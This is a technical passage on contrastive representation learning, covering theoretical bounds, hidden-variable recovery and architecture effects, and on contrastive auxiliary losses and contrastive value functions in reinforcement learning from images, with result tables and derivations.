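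They also use the bound to explain why contrastive learning copes well with unbalanced data. Common classes supply more of the negatives, so the classifier loss in the bound resembles *balanced softmax*, a loss that corrects for class frequency. In a test with labels, they trained classifiers on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest. Accuracy was 66.2% with ordinary cross-entropy, 75.9% with the InfoNCE-like loss with 2,000 sampled classes, and 76.1% with balanced softmax.

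All of this concerns the expected loss, but training minimises the loss on a finite sample. The 2019 bound on the difference between the two contained a factor that grew with the square root of the number of negatives, which again didn't fit experience well. Whiteley keeps the negatives inside an average, so under mild conditions the bound levels off as their number grows. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples but grows with the square root of the number of network parameters, and Whiteley acknowledges that it could be vacuous for large networks.

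### Positive pairs as a graph

In 2021, HaoChen and colleagues replaced the independence assumption with a weaker one about overlap. They used a graph with a node for every possible altered image, in which each edge is weighted by the probability that the two images it joins form a positive pair. Two photographs of dogs may have no direct link, but a chain of similar crops can connect them.

A small example shows how classes can emerge from such a graph. Suppose there are only four altered images, all equally common. A and B show dogs, and C and D show cats. Each row gives the probability of each positive for one context:

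| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

HaoChen and colleagues analysed the *spectral contrastive loss*, which is easier to handle than InfoNCE:

−2 E_real[z_x · z_c] + E_decoy[(z_x · z_c)²]

Averaging r times the score over decoys gives the same result as averaging the score over real pairs. The loss therefore equals E_decoy[(z_x · z_c − r)²] minus a constant, so training fits dot products to the density ratios. Word2vec does something similar with their logarithms. (The chi-squared loss in the CIFAR-100 comparison also has this form.)

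If the representation has only two numbers, the best fit uses the two eigenvectors of the table with the largest eigenvalues. These are (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 0.8. A and B both get the representation (1, 0.89), and C and D both get (1, −0.89), so a linear classifier can separate dogs from cats. The differences between A and B and between C and D have eigenvalues of only 0.5, so the representation leaves them out.

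In general, if a representation of d numbers minimises the loss, the error of a linear classifier that uses it is at most a constant times α/λ. Here α is the probability of misjudging an image's class from an altered copy, and λ is 1 minus the (d + 1)th largest eigenvalue, which is 0.5 in the example. The bound is useful if altered copies of images from different classes rarely coincide and the graph does not split into more than d loosely connected parts.

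The bound is weak if real data has little overlap. In *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases*, Saunshi, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match altered copies of CIFAR-10 images to their originals among 5,000 images of the same class. It was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also proved that if the error rate on this task is ε, λ is at most about 2ε when there are far more images than numbers in the representation. If the error were 0.5% for a whole dataset, λ would be at most about 0.01, and the bound would be at least about 100α times the constant.

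With no overlap, the table in the example has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Every eigenvalue is then 1, and a representation that groups A with C and B with D has the same loss as one that groups the dogs together and the cats together.

### Recovering the hidden variables

Another line of theory starts from how the data arise. A few hidden variables, such as the position and colour of an object, determine each image, and the question is whether contrastive learning can recover them. Hyvärinen and Morioka connected contrastive learning to this problem in 2016, using the way signals change over time. Zimmermann and colleagues proved a version for InfoNCE in 2021, and Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026), in *The Loss Is Not Enough*, give a proof that requires less smoothness. The theorem assumes the following:

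- Every observation is x = m(h), where the hidden vector h is uniform on the unit sphere in k dimensions and different h give different x.
- If the context has the hidden vector h, then that of the positive, h′, has a density proportional to exp(κ h · h′), so nearby vectors are more likely.
- The negatives are independent observations, and their number tends to infinity.
- The encoder g can represent any function from observations to the unit sphere in k dimensions, and the score is g(x) · g(c)/τ with τ = 1/κ.

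Then every encoder that minimises the InfoNCE loss satisfies g(m(h)) = Ah for almost every h, where A is an *orthogonal* matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection).

To see why, write T(h) = g(m(h)). In the limit, the loss is, up to a constant, the cross-entropy between the true density of h′ given h and a model density proportional to exp(T(h) · T(h′)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two densities are equal, and they can be equal, since T(h) = h achieves it. Any minimiser must therefore satisfy

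T(h) · T(h′) = h · h′ + b(h)

where b(h) comes from the normalising constants. Swapping h and h′ changes neither dot product, so b(h) = b(h′), and b is a constant. Dot products of unit vectors lie between −1 and 1, and h · h′ comes arbitrarily close to both limits, so the constant must be zero.

T therefore preserves dot products. The images of k linearly independent hidden vectors under T have the same dot products with one another as the original vectors, so some orthogonal matrix A maps each vector to its image. The dot products of T(h) with these k images determine T(h), so T(h) = Ah.

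A linear probe on the representation does exactly as well as a linear probe on the hidden variables themselves. The theorem therefore explains why the representation arranges the information conveniently as well as preserving it.

The most doubtful assumption is that every hidden vector can occur in a positive. Zaliaduonis and colleagues call this the *diversity condition*, and the usual image alterations violate it because they never turn a dog into a cat. If positives always share some hidden coordinates exactly, an encoder can lower the loss by shrinking the coordinates that vary. A slight shrinkage moves positives closer together and barely reduces uniformity, so the encoder with the lowest loss distorts the hidden space.

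They tested this with hidden vectors on an ordinary sphere and several functions m. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the hidden vectors that a linear map from the representation can explain:

| Function m | All coordinates vary | One coordinate fixed | Fixed, corrected negatives | Fixed, encoder built to invert m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
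| separately rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The first three columns used a general fully connected network. With the corrected negatives, which share the fixed coordinate with the context, recovering the hidden space becomes an optimal solution, but not the only one. The last column shows what a suitable architecture can achieve, although in practice nobody knows m well enough to build its inverse.

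A low R² is not always a problem, because most alterations are meant to vary only things that a later task can ignore, and distorting those may do no harm. But if some coordinates stay fixed, the theorem gives no guarantee for a task that needs distances in the full hidden space.

### Why the architecture matters

Good and useless representations can have equally low loss, which is a problem for several of these theories. Saunshi and colleagues demonstrated this with inputs made of many coordinates, each 1 or −1. The label depends on only a few coordinates, and altering an input multiplies all the others by a random factor between 0 and 1. This leaves the coordinates that determine the label unchanged, but it also preserves the signs of the others. The signs still identify the original input, so a flexible encoder can map each input's altered copies anywhere, regardless of its label.

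| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| constructed, good | 4.939 | 100% |
| constructed, useless | 4.939 | 50% |
| neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| neural network with weight decay | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The linear encoder has the highest loss but almost perfect accuracy. Weight decay, which keeps the weights small, adds 15 points to the network's accuracy without lowering its loss. So the training procedure matters as well as the architecture.

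More generally, Saunshi and colleagues proved that if altered copies of different inputs never coincide and there are many more inputs than numbers in the representation, one can reassign the inputs of any representation so that the loss is no higher but a linear classifier does little better than guessing. No guarantee based only on the data, the alterations and the value of the loss can rule out this failure. For linear encoders, they proved a guarantee that works in the example. If the label is one of the k unaltered coordinates, the error is at most 32k times the amount by which the spectral loss exceeds that of the best linear encoder.

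They found the same problem in ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, they added a few pseudorandom pixels to each image so that copies of different images could never coincide. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, which relies on fully connected layers, reached a much lower loss than a ResNet-18, but their features were nearly useless. The ResNet ignored the added pixels and kept its accuracy. With SimCLR's usual alterations, all three architectures behaved alike, but a deliberately modified training procedure could still produce representations with low loss and poor accuracy.

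*A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (HaoChen and Ma, 2022) extends the theory to account for the encoder's architecture. It shows that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This helps explain why a representation can work with far fewer dimensions than the data has clusters. Under the earlier graph theory, if every photograph formed its own cluster, a representation would need about as many dimensions as there are photographs.

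The architecture should matter most when the alterations leave many solutions open. Zaliaduonis and colleagues looked for this effect on CIFAR-10 with three networks of about 11 million parameters each. Under every set of alterations, the ResNet-18 did best, a vision transformer came second, and the fully connected network did worst. That ranking alone is weak evidence, since convolutional networks also tend to do better on small images when trained with labels. The stronger evidence is that the gap between the ResNet and the fully connected network widened substantially when training left out random cropping.

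## Contrastive losses added to reinforcement learning from images

A linear probe tests an encoder on a fixed set of labelled data, but an agent that learns to act from images has no labels and collects its own data as it learns. Its only guidance for learning both to interpret images and to choose actions is the reward, a single number per step that is almost always zero in many tasks.

One can measure how much harder it is to learn from images by giving the same algorithm the true positions and speeds of the objects instead. *CURL* (Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel, 2020) reports this comparison for the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated robot tasks, each with a best possible score of about 1,000. After 500,000 steps of training, an agent learning to make a two-legged figure walk scored 948 with the true positions and speeds and 42 with images.

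### Two losses, one encoder

The usual remedy is an *auxiliary loss*, which trains the same encoder without using the reward. Both the policy and a value network take the encoder's output as input. The value network estimates the total reward to expect after each possible action. Training then minimises

reward loss + w × contrastive loss

where w is a fixed weight. The encoder receives gradients from both terms and the policy only from the first. After training, the parts that serve only the contrastive loss are no longer needed. A stricter version blocks the gradient of the reward loss before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns from the contrastive loss alone.

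Van den Oord and colleagues added a CPC loss to an agent trained in DeepMind Lab, a collection of first-person 3D games. The agent used a standard design, advantage actor-critic (A2C), and already had a convolutional encoder for single frames and a recurrent network that summarised the frames so far. They only had to add the matrices W_k, which predicted the encoder's output up to 30 steps ahead. The agent did not store old experience, so the predictions had to adapt whenever the policy changed.

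After 1 billion frames, the contrastive loss had improved the agent on four of five tasks, including finding goals in a maze and solving a puzzle with keys and doors. The loss neither helped nor hurt on the fifth task, laser tag against three opponents. Van den Oord and colleagues suspect that this game needs no memory, because a player only has to react to what is visible. The evidence is learning curves for the five tasks, and Srinivas and colleagues call the gains marginal.

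### CURL, step by step

*CURL* (contrastive unsupervised representations for reinforcement learning) does not predict the future. Like SimCLR and MoCo, it matches two altered copies of the same observation. On the control tasks, each training step works as follows:

1. Draw 512 observations from the *replay buffer*, a store of the agent's past experience. Each observation is a stack of three successive frames, so it shows movement as well as position.
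2. Cut two random crops of 84 × 84 pixels out of each 100 × 100 observation, using the same position for all three frames in a stack.
3. Pass the first crop through the query encoder to get a vector q, and the second through the key encoder to get a vector k. Each has 50 numbers.
4. Compute the bilinear score qᵀWk for every query with every key. The key from the same observation is the positive, and the other 511 are negatives. The contrastive loss is InfoNCE.
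5. Pass q to the reinforcement learning algorithm and compute the reward loss. The algorithm here is soft actor-critic (SAC), where "critic" means the value network and not the score s.
6. Update the query encoder with both gradients, equally weighted. Then move the key encoder slightly towards it, as in MoCo but with m = 0.95.

All the images show the same simulated scene, so the floor and sky are as common in the negatives as in the positive and cancel out of the density ratio. To find the right key, the encoder has to represent what changes between observations, mainly the robot's pose and movement. Contrasting whole stacks of frames worked better than contrasting single frames on most tasks. The exceptions were reaching for a target and catching a ball in a cup, where a single frame apparently shows enough.

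These are the average scores after 500,000 steps:

| Task | SAC from images | Dreamer | CURL | SAC from true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spin an object with a finger | 179 | 796 | 926 | 923 |
| swing up a pole on a cart | 419 | 762 | 841 | 848 |
| reach a target | 145 | 793 | 929 | 923 |
| run (cheetah) | 197 | 570 | 518 | 795 |
| walk | 42 | 897 | 902 | 948 |
| catch a ball in a cup | 312 | 879 | 959 | 974 |

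Dreamer learns a *world model*, a network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and uses it for planning. CURL beat Dreamer on five of the six tasks, and after only 100,000 steps its median score was 1.9 times Dreamer's. CURL also eventually came close to matching the agent with the true state, except in running. After 100,000 steps it was still behind that agent on five of the six tasks, with a walking score of 403, for example, compared with 891.

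The first column overstates the contrastive loss's contribution, because the agent in that column learned from uncropped images. In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues used crops only for the contrastive loss and gave SAC the full images. The average score was twice that of plain SAC, so the loss helps by itself. But the agent did better on most tasks when SAC received the crops as well.

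On Atari, the usual test of fast learning allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games, about two hours of play. Researchers report the human-normalised score,

(agent − random player) / (human − random player)

CURL had a median of 17.5%, compared with 16.1% for Data-Efficient Rainbow, the algorithm to which it adds a contrastive loss, and CURL did better in 19 of the games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) attributes this lead to a difference in how the two agents were scored. Under CURL's evaluation protocol, Data-Efficient Rainbow scored far above CURL. *BarlowRL* (Cagatan and Akgun, 2023) collects comparable scores from later publications, with medians of 9.2% for CURL and 18.9% for Data-Efficient Rainbow.

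### Is it the loss or the crops?

Two other methods from 2020 kept the altered images and dropped the contrastive loss. *RAD* (reinforcement learning with augmented data) trains the agent on randomly cropped or shifted images. *DrQ* (data-regularized Q) also averages the value estimates for two altered copies of each observation. Moving an image by a few pixels should not change the value of an action, and both methods train the value network directly to reflect this.

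*Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020) reports a higher median Atari score for DrQ than for CURL. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that both RAD and DrQ outperformed CURL on Atari and on the control tasks. They argue that the two methods optimise the reward directly and should be expected to do better where rewards are plentiful. A contrastive loss does not depend on the reward, so it could train an encoder before any reward is available or for several tasks at once. As evidence, they trained CURL with the reward gradient blocked from the convolutional layers of its encoder. The agent still learned nearly optimal behaviour on most tasks, although it did much worse on the cheetah running task.

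Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, tested the question more broadly. They added many auxiliary losses to the same agents and trained them on the same amount of data. The losses included CURL, methods without negatives such as BYOL, image reconstruction, recognising whether an image had been rotated, and predicting an action, reward or next representation. They also ran an automated search for the best weighted combination of losses.

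On six control tasks, with ten runs per method, 11 of 19 methods with an auxiliary loss failed to beat SAC with random crops alone. Two losses made the agent worse than SAC with no augmentation. No single loss did better than RAD or DrQ. The best combination of losses from the search slightly outperformed RAD but not DrQ. Scores also depended heavily on the details of the cropping, rising and then falling as the crops became stronger.

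The results differed outside the control tasks. On seven Atari games, augmenting the images for the reward loss made the agent worse, and only reconstructing the image, which had not stood out on the control tasks, clearly helped. On a real robot arm that had to reach for an object, the agent learned nothing useful without augmentation, and SAC with plain random crops beat CURL, DrQ and the searched combination. Li and colleagues conclude that no loss or augmentation is best everywhere.

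This is good evidence against adding CURL's loss to an agent that already trains on well-chosen crops. It is weaker evidence about CPC, because the only contrastive losses in the study were CURL and two variants, all of which take the positive from the same moment as the context.

### Positives from a later moment

Anand, Racah and colleagues again paired frames from different times in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019). Their method, *ST-DIM* (spatiotemporal deep infomax), takes the positive from the next frame and the negatives from other frames in the batch. One loss matches the representation of the whole current frame with each small patch of the next frame, and the other matches each patch with the patch in the same place one frame later. Splitting the task this way forces the encoder to represent every part of the screen, including small objects such as a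 ball. Each smaller task also involves less mutual information, which makes the bound tighter.

To test what the encoder had learned, they used the source code of 22 games to find where the console's memory stored 308 variables, such as the positions of the player and the enemies. Linear probes then predicted these variables. The table gives the average F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is at most 1, for six of the games:

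| Game | Untrained | Predicting pixels | CPC | ST-DIM | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Berzerk | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Bowling | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Boxing | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Breakout | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Demon Attack | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

These figures show that the information is present and accessible, but not that an agent plays better with it. Stooke, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested that directly in *Decoupling Representation Learning from Reinforcement Learning*. Their loss, *Augmented Temporal Contrast* (ATC), pairs observations from different times, as CPC does, and alters the images, as CURL does. The context is one observation and the positive is another from a few steps later, both shifted at random by a few pixels. A slowly updated encoder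 produces the positive's vector, a small network adjusts the context's vector to predict it, and a bilinear score compares the prediction with the positive's vector.

They blocked the reward gradient, so that ATC alone trained the encoder. On all six control tasks, the agent did about as well as, or better than, one trained entirely on the reward. The reward-trained agent also learned from shifted images, so this comparison, unlike the first column of CURL's table, accounts for augmentation. The gain was clearest where rewards were rare: ATC made learning much faster when the agent got a reward only for a pole that stood upright.

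The same thing happened in laser tag. An untrained agent sees opponents constantly but almost never hits one, so the agent trained on the reward alone stayed at an average score of zero. ATC could learn what opponents look like without any hits, and its agent improved. The game may well not need memory, as van den Oord and colleagues suspected, but a contrastive loss can still help if the reward is too rare to train the encoder.

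In a maze where the goal is seldom in view, ATC did slightly worse than training on the reward. Stooke and colleagues fixed this by drawing the training images more often from moments with high returns, but the encoder then depended on the reward. On Atari, training the encoder with ATC alone was enough in five of eight games but did badly in Breakout and Space Invaders. Adding ATC to the reward loss improved results in both of those games.

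To compare the losses directly, Stooke and colleagues trained encoders on recordings of partly trained agents, then froze the encoders and trained new agents on top of them. ATC did as well as or better than CURL's loss on four control tasks. It was similar to CPC in the maze and clearly better in laser tag. A single encoder trained on four control tasks also worked on four new ones, but sharing one encoder among eight Atari games gave mixed results. The control agents needed shifted images even with a frozen encoder, so augmentation also helps the layers after the encoder, and a better encoder can't replace it.

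None of these losses takes account of the agent's actions. You, Arenz and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Contrastive Learning with Dynamic Models for Reinforcement Learning from Images*, point out that a prediction made without actions averages over what the agent tended to do when it collected the data, so what the encoder learns depends on the policy used then. Their loss includes the action in the context it uses to predict the next state. An earlier method, *CPC|Action*, conditions each of CPC's predictions on the actions the agent takes between the present and the predicted step. Guo, Azar and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Predictive Belief Representations*, tested whether its representations could predict hidden facts, such as the agent's position in a 3D maze, and the uncertainty about them. In visually complex surroundings, accurate representations required both conditioning on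 actions and predicting several steps ahead.

### What a representation has to keep

In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (2021), Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues explained why actions matter. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected future reward after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. A representation is *sufficient* if any two states with the same representation have the same Q*(s, a) for every action. Q-learning, a standard algorithm for estimating these values, can then find the optimal policy from the representation alone. If states with the same representation are only guaranteed to have the same best action, the representation can still express the optimal policy, but the agent may not be able to learn it.

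They asked which objectives always produce a sufficient representation when the encoder reaches the maximum exactly and the data covers every state:

| Objective | What it maximises | Always sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| forward | I(z_{t+1}; z_t, a_t) | yes, if the reward depends only on the state |
| state-only (CPC, ST-DIM, ATC) | I(z_{t+k}; z_t) | no |
| inverse | I(a_t; z_{t+k}), given z_t | no |

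The proof for the forward objective starts from its maximum, which is the information that the true state and action carry about the next state. If the representation reaches this maximum, also knowing the true state would not improve the forecast of later states, or of future rewards, which depend only on those states. Two states with the same representation therefore have the same values.

The counterexample for the state-only objective has four states and two actions, and only state s₂ gives a reward. From s₀ and s₃ the agent moves to s₁ or s₂, and from s₁ and s₂ it moves to s₀ or s₃. The action determines which, but the action that leads to s₂ from s₀ leads to s₁ from s₃, and vice versa. Suppose the data come from an agent that picks its actions at random, and compare an encoder that separates all four states with one that gives s₀ and s₃ the same representation:

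| | State-only information | Forward information |
|---|---|---|
| four separate states | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |
| s₀ and s₃ merged | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |

Each entry is the entropy of the next representation minus the entropy that remains once the current one (and, in the last column, the action) is known. Merging the two states makes the next representation easier to predict but also leaves less to predict. These effects cancel in the state-only objective, which therefore has the same value for a good encoder and a bad one, while the forward objective loses a bit. With s₀ and s₃ merged, both actions appear to lead to the reward half the time. Rakelly and colleagues computed a return of 0.5 for the merged representation and 1.0 for the original states.

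The inverse objective fails for a different reason. It trains the encoder to identify the agent's action from its effects, so the encoder may ignore anything the agent doesn't control. For example, a self-driving car's encoder could leave out the colour of the traffic light. Adding a loss for predicting the current reward does not solve the problem in general.

Both failures appeared in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them and trained agents on top of them. The inverse encoder represented the fruit poorly, and its agents learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. Each action reset the gripper's position, so under random play its current position did not help predict the next one. A probe on the state-only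 encoder predicted the gripper's position only about as well as chance. The forward encoder worked in both versions.

These results show that a state-only objective can fail, but not that it usually does. ATC is a state-only objective and did well on most tasks. If the policy and the environment are both deterministic, the state determines the action, so the state-only objective is sufficient. In the usual design with two losses, the encoder can also learn about the gripper from the reward.

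### Distracting backgrounds

Rakelly and colleagues made the game harder by drawing ten coloured circles at random in the background at every step. Agents trained from images using only the reward did badly. The encoders trained with insufficient objectives also did worse than before, but agents using the forward encoder still played well.

The forward encoder could ignore the circles because random noise cancels out of the density ratio when the positive comes from a later moment. The circles would not cancel for CURL, whose two crops show the same frame, so its encoder could find the right key from the circles alone, without representing the paddle or the fruit.

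A background that moves predictably is a harder case for the forward objective. If the circles bounce, their current positions help to predict the next frame, so the objective rewards the encoder for representing them even though they are irrelevant to the game. The forward encoder still worked in a test with bouncing circles, but Rakelly and colleagues expect that a more complex moving background could use up an encoder's limited capacity and leave too little to represent the fruit. They also conjecture that no smaller representation would be sufficient for every possible reward. If they are right, an encoder needs some information about the task to discard a predictable background safely.

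### Prediction without negatives, and world models

Much of the later work on auxiliary losses still predicts future representations but uses no negatives. *Self-predictive representations* (SPR) uses the current representation and the agent's next few actions to predict the representations that follow, with a loss like BYOL's. *BarlowRL* instead keeps CURL's crops, slowly updated encoder and underlying algorithm, but replaces InfoNCE with the Barlow Twins loss. Cagatan and Akgun report these human-normalised scores for the 26 Atari games after two hours of play. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores.

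| Method | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| Data-Efficient Rainbow | 18.9% | 18.3% |
| DrQ (augmentation only) | 21.1% | 22.3% |
| CURL | 9.2% | 11.3% |
| BarlowRL | 29.6% | 27.8% |
| SPR | 39.6% | 33.7% |

The difference between CURL and BarlowRL suggests that InfoNCE itself was a problem here. Cagatan and Akgun suspect that the small batches were the cause. CURL used batches of 32 on Atari, which leaves only 31 negatives, compared with 511 on the control tasks. SPR's lead over CURL is harder to interpret because SPR also predicts the future and uses the actions.

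The shortage of negatives is most severe in *streaming* reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from each step as it happens and then discards it. This saves memory on small devices. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, added SPR and CURL to a streaming agent called QRC(λ). Both methods could keep five recent observations. These are the human-normalised scores on 26 Atari games after 40 million frames:

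| Auxiliary loss | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2% | 3% |
| CURL | −1% | −1% |
| SPR, one step ahead | 31% | 46% |
| SPR, three steps ahead | 49% | 49% |
| SPR, five steps ahead | 46% | 61% |

The agent learned nothing with CURL. Five observations provide very few negatives, and successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so even these few hardly differ from the positive. The experiment shows that CURL is unsuitable for streaming, but it is only weak evidence about contrastive losses with large batches. The size of SPR's gain depends on the agent. QRC(λ) was unusually weak on Atari without an auxiliary loss, and for a streaming version of the standard DQN algorithm, SPR raised the interquartile mean from 12% to 22%.

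For a third agent, Stream Q(λ), SPR at first did harm, lowering the interquartile mean from 23% to 13%. The two losses were often pushing the shared encoder in opposite directions. Nilaksh and colleagues therefore removed the part of the SPR update u that lay along the reward update v:

u − (u · v / ‖v‖²) v

Together with a similar correction against SPR's own recent gradients, this raised the score to 37%.

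Contrastive prediction is also used to train world models. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) trains a world model with a version of CPC conditioned on the sequence of future actions, to improve its predictions and representations. Other researchers have dropped the separate reward loss and use the contrastive score as a value function.

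## Contrastive scores used as value functions

An agent with an auxiliary loss such as CURL's trains its encoder with one loss and its value network with another. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single contrastive loss can train both if the task is to reach a given state. The context is a state and an action, and the positive is a state the agent reached later. The score is then a value function, and the agent needs no reward from its surroundings.

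In *goal-conditioned* reinforcement learning, the agent receives the current state s and a goal g, such as an image of a block in the desired place. The policy π(a|s, g) has to choose actions that lead to the goal. Since s is the state here, f denotes the contrastive score.

### Why the score is a value

Define the reward at each step as (1 − γ) times the probability density of reaching g at the next step. The discount γ is a number below 1, typically 0.99, that makes distant rewards count less. Nobody ever computes this reward, which serves only to define the value. If p_k(g|s, a) is the density of being at g exactly k steps after taking action a in state s, the expected discounted sum of rewards is

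Q(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) Σ_{k≥1} γ^{k−1} p_k(g|s, a)

The weights (1 − γ)γ^{k−1} are the probabilities of a geometric distribution, so Q is a probability density over future states, called the *discounted state occupancy*. A sample from it is the state the agent reaches after k steps, where k is drawn from the geometric distribution. With γ = 0.99, the average k is 100 steps.

Contrastive training needs only such samples. Take a state and action from a recorded trajectory, draw k, and use the state k steps later as the positive. Draw the negatives in the same way from other trajectories, so that their density p(g) is the average occupancy over all recorded states and actions. With equal numbers of real and decoy pairs, exp(f) for the best binary classifier is the density ratio, so

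exp(f(s, a, g)) = p(g|s, a) / p(g) = Q(s, a, g) / p(g)

The divisor p(g) depends on the goal but not on the action. Suppose the future visit density Q at a goal is 0.30 after one action and 0.10 after another, and the average density p(g) is 0.05. The scores are log 6 = 1.79 and log 2 = 0.69, in the same order as the densities, so the agent can pick the better action without knowing p(g). Scores for different goals are not comparable. A rarely visited goal with Q = 0.03 and p(g) = 0.001 would score log 30 = 3.40, higher than both scores above, although its Q is lower.

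### Training the critic and the policy

The critic, now also the value network, consists of two encoders, φ for states with actions and ψ for goals, and f is the dot product of their outputs. One training step looks like this:

```
s, a = N states and actions from the replay buffer
k    = N random gaps, with P(k) = (1 - γ) γ^(k-1)
x    = the states k steps later in the same trajectories

F = φ(s, a) @ transpose(ψ(x))          # F[i, j] = f(s_i, a_i, x_j)
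critic_loss = binary_cross_entropy(F, identity_matrix)

g     = N random states from the buffer
a_new = sample(policy(s, g))
actor_loss = -mean(f(s, a_new, g))
```

The critic uses the same loss that SigLIP later applied to images and captions, except that SigLIP added a temperature and an offset. With N = 256, each positive comes with 255 negatives. This lowers the optimal critic's score by ln 255 for every action, so it doesn't change which action scores highest. The actor's loss trains the policy to choose actions with a high score. The agent then collects more data, and training repeats. In tests, the actor did best when trained on random goals. Goals taken from the same trajectory's future worked badly, perhaps because they are too easy to reach.

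With InfoNCE, the scores can rank actions wrongly because the free factor a(c) depends on the context, which now includes the action. If the factor were 1 for the better action in the example and 4 for the other, the scores would be log 6 and log 8, and the agent would choose the worse action. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a small penalty, the square of ln Σ exp(f) over the candidates, which pushes the factor towards the same value for all actions. Another solution is to train the classifier to find the right state and action for a given goal, so that the free factor depends only on the goal.

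### Results from images

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms and mazes, using 64 × 64 pixel images as both observations and goals. Their main baseline used *hindsight relabelling*, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal. Most methods made progress on the two easiest of the five tasks, and contrastive RL did best on the three harder ones. It was the only method to make any progress at pushing an object with a Sawyer robot arm or moving one between bins, though it succeeded less than half the time. (The same paper later reports a 75% success rate for pushing in another experiment, without explaining the difference.) The success rate was about 35% when the camera was attached to the moving arm, so that the object was out of view at first.

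Adding DrQ's augmentation, image reconstruction or CURL's loss to the baseline helped on some tasks, but contrastive RL beat all three combinations on every task. It used no augmentation or auxiliary loss, and whether they would improve it remains open. The encoder still failed when the table changed colour. An agent pushed a black block to its goal in 78% of trials and a red block in 73%, but its success rate fell to 0% when the white table was made yellow, because the table had looked the same throughout training.

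A second baseline fitted the density of future states directly instead of the ratio. It did best on a maze task where the goal was two coordinates. On a pushing task with goals of varying size, contrastive RL outperformed this baseline once the goal had four or more coordinates. This fits the argument for learning ratios instead of densities.

### What the value leaves out

The learned value is that of the average policy that collected the data, so it can rank actions wrongly for an agent trying to reach g. Suppose action A leads to a junction from which the agent goes on to g only if g is its goal, while action B leads to g by chance 20% of the time. If g was the goal in one in ten of the recorded runs through the junction, A leads to g in only 10% of the data and the critic scores B higher, even though an agent trying to reach g would always succeed with A.

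To prove that training improves the policy, Eysenbach and colleagues added a filtering step. It keeps a piece of trajectory only if the policy would have been about equally likely to produce it with the original goal as with the state it actually reached as the goal. If the ratio of the two probabilities is within ε of 1, one round of training lowers the return for any goal by at most 2γε/(1 − γ). The proof also assumes a perfect critic and a finite number of states and actions. The return can't exceed 1 in that setting, so with γ = 0.99 the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. In experiments the filter sometimes made results worse, and the main results don't use it.

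The third limit comes from learning on whole trajectories. If some recordings go from A to B and others from B to C, but none from A to C, then C is never a positive for A. The loss lowers the score for reaching C from A, even though the data contain a route through B.

### Joining trajectories with temporal differences

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning estimates the value of a state from the value of the next one. The occupancy allows this because the state after a random gap is either the next state s′ (with probability 1 − γ) or a state that follows from there. For the density ratio this gives

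exp(f(s, a, g)) = (1 − γ) p(s′ = g|s, a) / p(g) + γ E[exp(f(s′, a′, g))]

where a′ is the action the current policy would take at s′ with goal g. *C-learning*, an earlier method by three of the same researchers, trains a binary classifier to satisfy this equation. It uses the next state as a positive with weight 1 − γ, and random goals as further positives with weight γ exp(f(s′, a′, g)). Information about C can now reach A through B. Because a′ comes from the policy for g, the value also belongs to that policy rather than to the average. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that C-learning is a form of contrastive RL. It did better than their simpler method on three tasks and worse on others, and the sum of the two losses was consistently among the best.

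Zheng and colleagues did the same for InfoNCE in contrastive difference predictive coding, or *TD InfoNCE*. Its loss has two parts:

1. With weight 1 − γ, the classifier has to pick the next state s′ out of N candidates, as usual.
2. With weight γ, all N candidates are random states. A slowly updated copy of the critic scores them from s′ and a′, and its softmax probabilities become the labels for (s, a).

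For example, if exp(f) from s′ and a′ is 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 for four candidates, the softmax divides each value by their sum, 8, to give labels of 0.75, 0.125, 0.0625 and 0.0625. This division also removes the free factor.

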